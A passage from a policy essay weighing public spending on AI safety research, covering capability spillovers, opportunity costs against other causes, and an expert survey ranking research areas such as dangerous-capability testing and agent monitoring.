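Public money might also pay for work that companies would do anyway, though evidence from medical research is mildly reassuring. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for findings that rivals would copy rather than product fixes that customers already demand.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

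Some safety research also makes AI more capable, as methods for training models on human feedback did. A grant that brings dangerous systems forward by a few months may do more harm than good. Gan found that, in the model, a regulator loses little by committing in advance to a fixed share for safety, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, the regulator needs to know how much safety work advances capability before it can tell how much it can afford to spend.

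Funders can favor work that seems less likely to speed up development, such as testing for dangerous abilities and guarding models against theft, over research on how models learn. Tests can still speed up development, because a company can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. Publishing the overall results while keeping the test questions secret would limit this.

### Whether other problems deserve the money more

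A government could spend the same money on present harms, such as fraud and biased decisions, or on pandemics and poverty. Compared with these alternatives, the break-even calculation for CAISSI is too generous, because it values a life at $10 million and many programmes save lives for far less. Charities that hand out malaria nets can save one for roughly $5,000. To save lives more cheaply than that, the $27 million would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 7 in 10 million, counting everyone on Earth. That is still a small change, but it is more than 80 times the reduction needed when counting only Americans and valuing each life at $10 million.

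This objection is weaker in practice because the budgets are so small. Closing CAISI would free too little money to make a visible difference to any large public programme, and Congress would be unlikely to spend it on malaria nets. The objection would be much stronger against spending $310 billion a year, which could only come from higher taxes or deep cuts elsewhere. Some testing also addresses both present and future risks, since a model that helps amateurs make a virus is a danger now as well as a warning about later systems.

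### What researchers would fund, and how much they could use

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks of AI should have a higher priority, but a finance ministry can infer little from this about how much to spend.

A survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy comes closer. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first was whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25.

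| Research area | Importance | Progress for $10 million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

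Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities, work that AISI and CAISSI already do. The top-scoring area could also speed up development, because a company that can predict what a larger model will do can better decide what to build.

The order within the table means very little, because only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part and most of the leading areas got only three or four ratings. Agent monitoring has the firmest result, with nine. The survey mainly recruited people who had written important papers in these areas and asked them to rate the areas they knew. They were the best-informed people to ask, but many had a career interest in rating their own subject as important and worth another $10 million.

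Even so, the answers help show whether the field could absorb more money. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. Giving each of the 105 areas $10 million over two years would cost about $525 million a year. That is many times the combined budgets of AISI and CAISSI, but less than 0.2% of Jones's $310 billion.

O'Brien and colleagues list eight areas of work that respondents considered very important but too hard to address with $10 million, including protecting models from theft and understanding how they reason internally. For the security work, they suggest coordinated programmes lasting two to five years. They also describe a shortage of skilled researchers, so a government that wanted to spend the full $525 million a year would do better to increase its spending gradually, starting with training, computing power and access to models.
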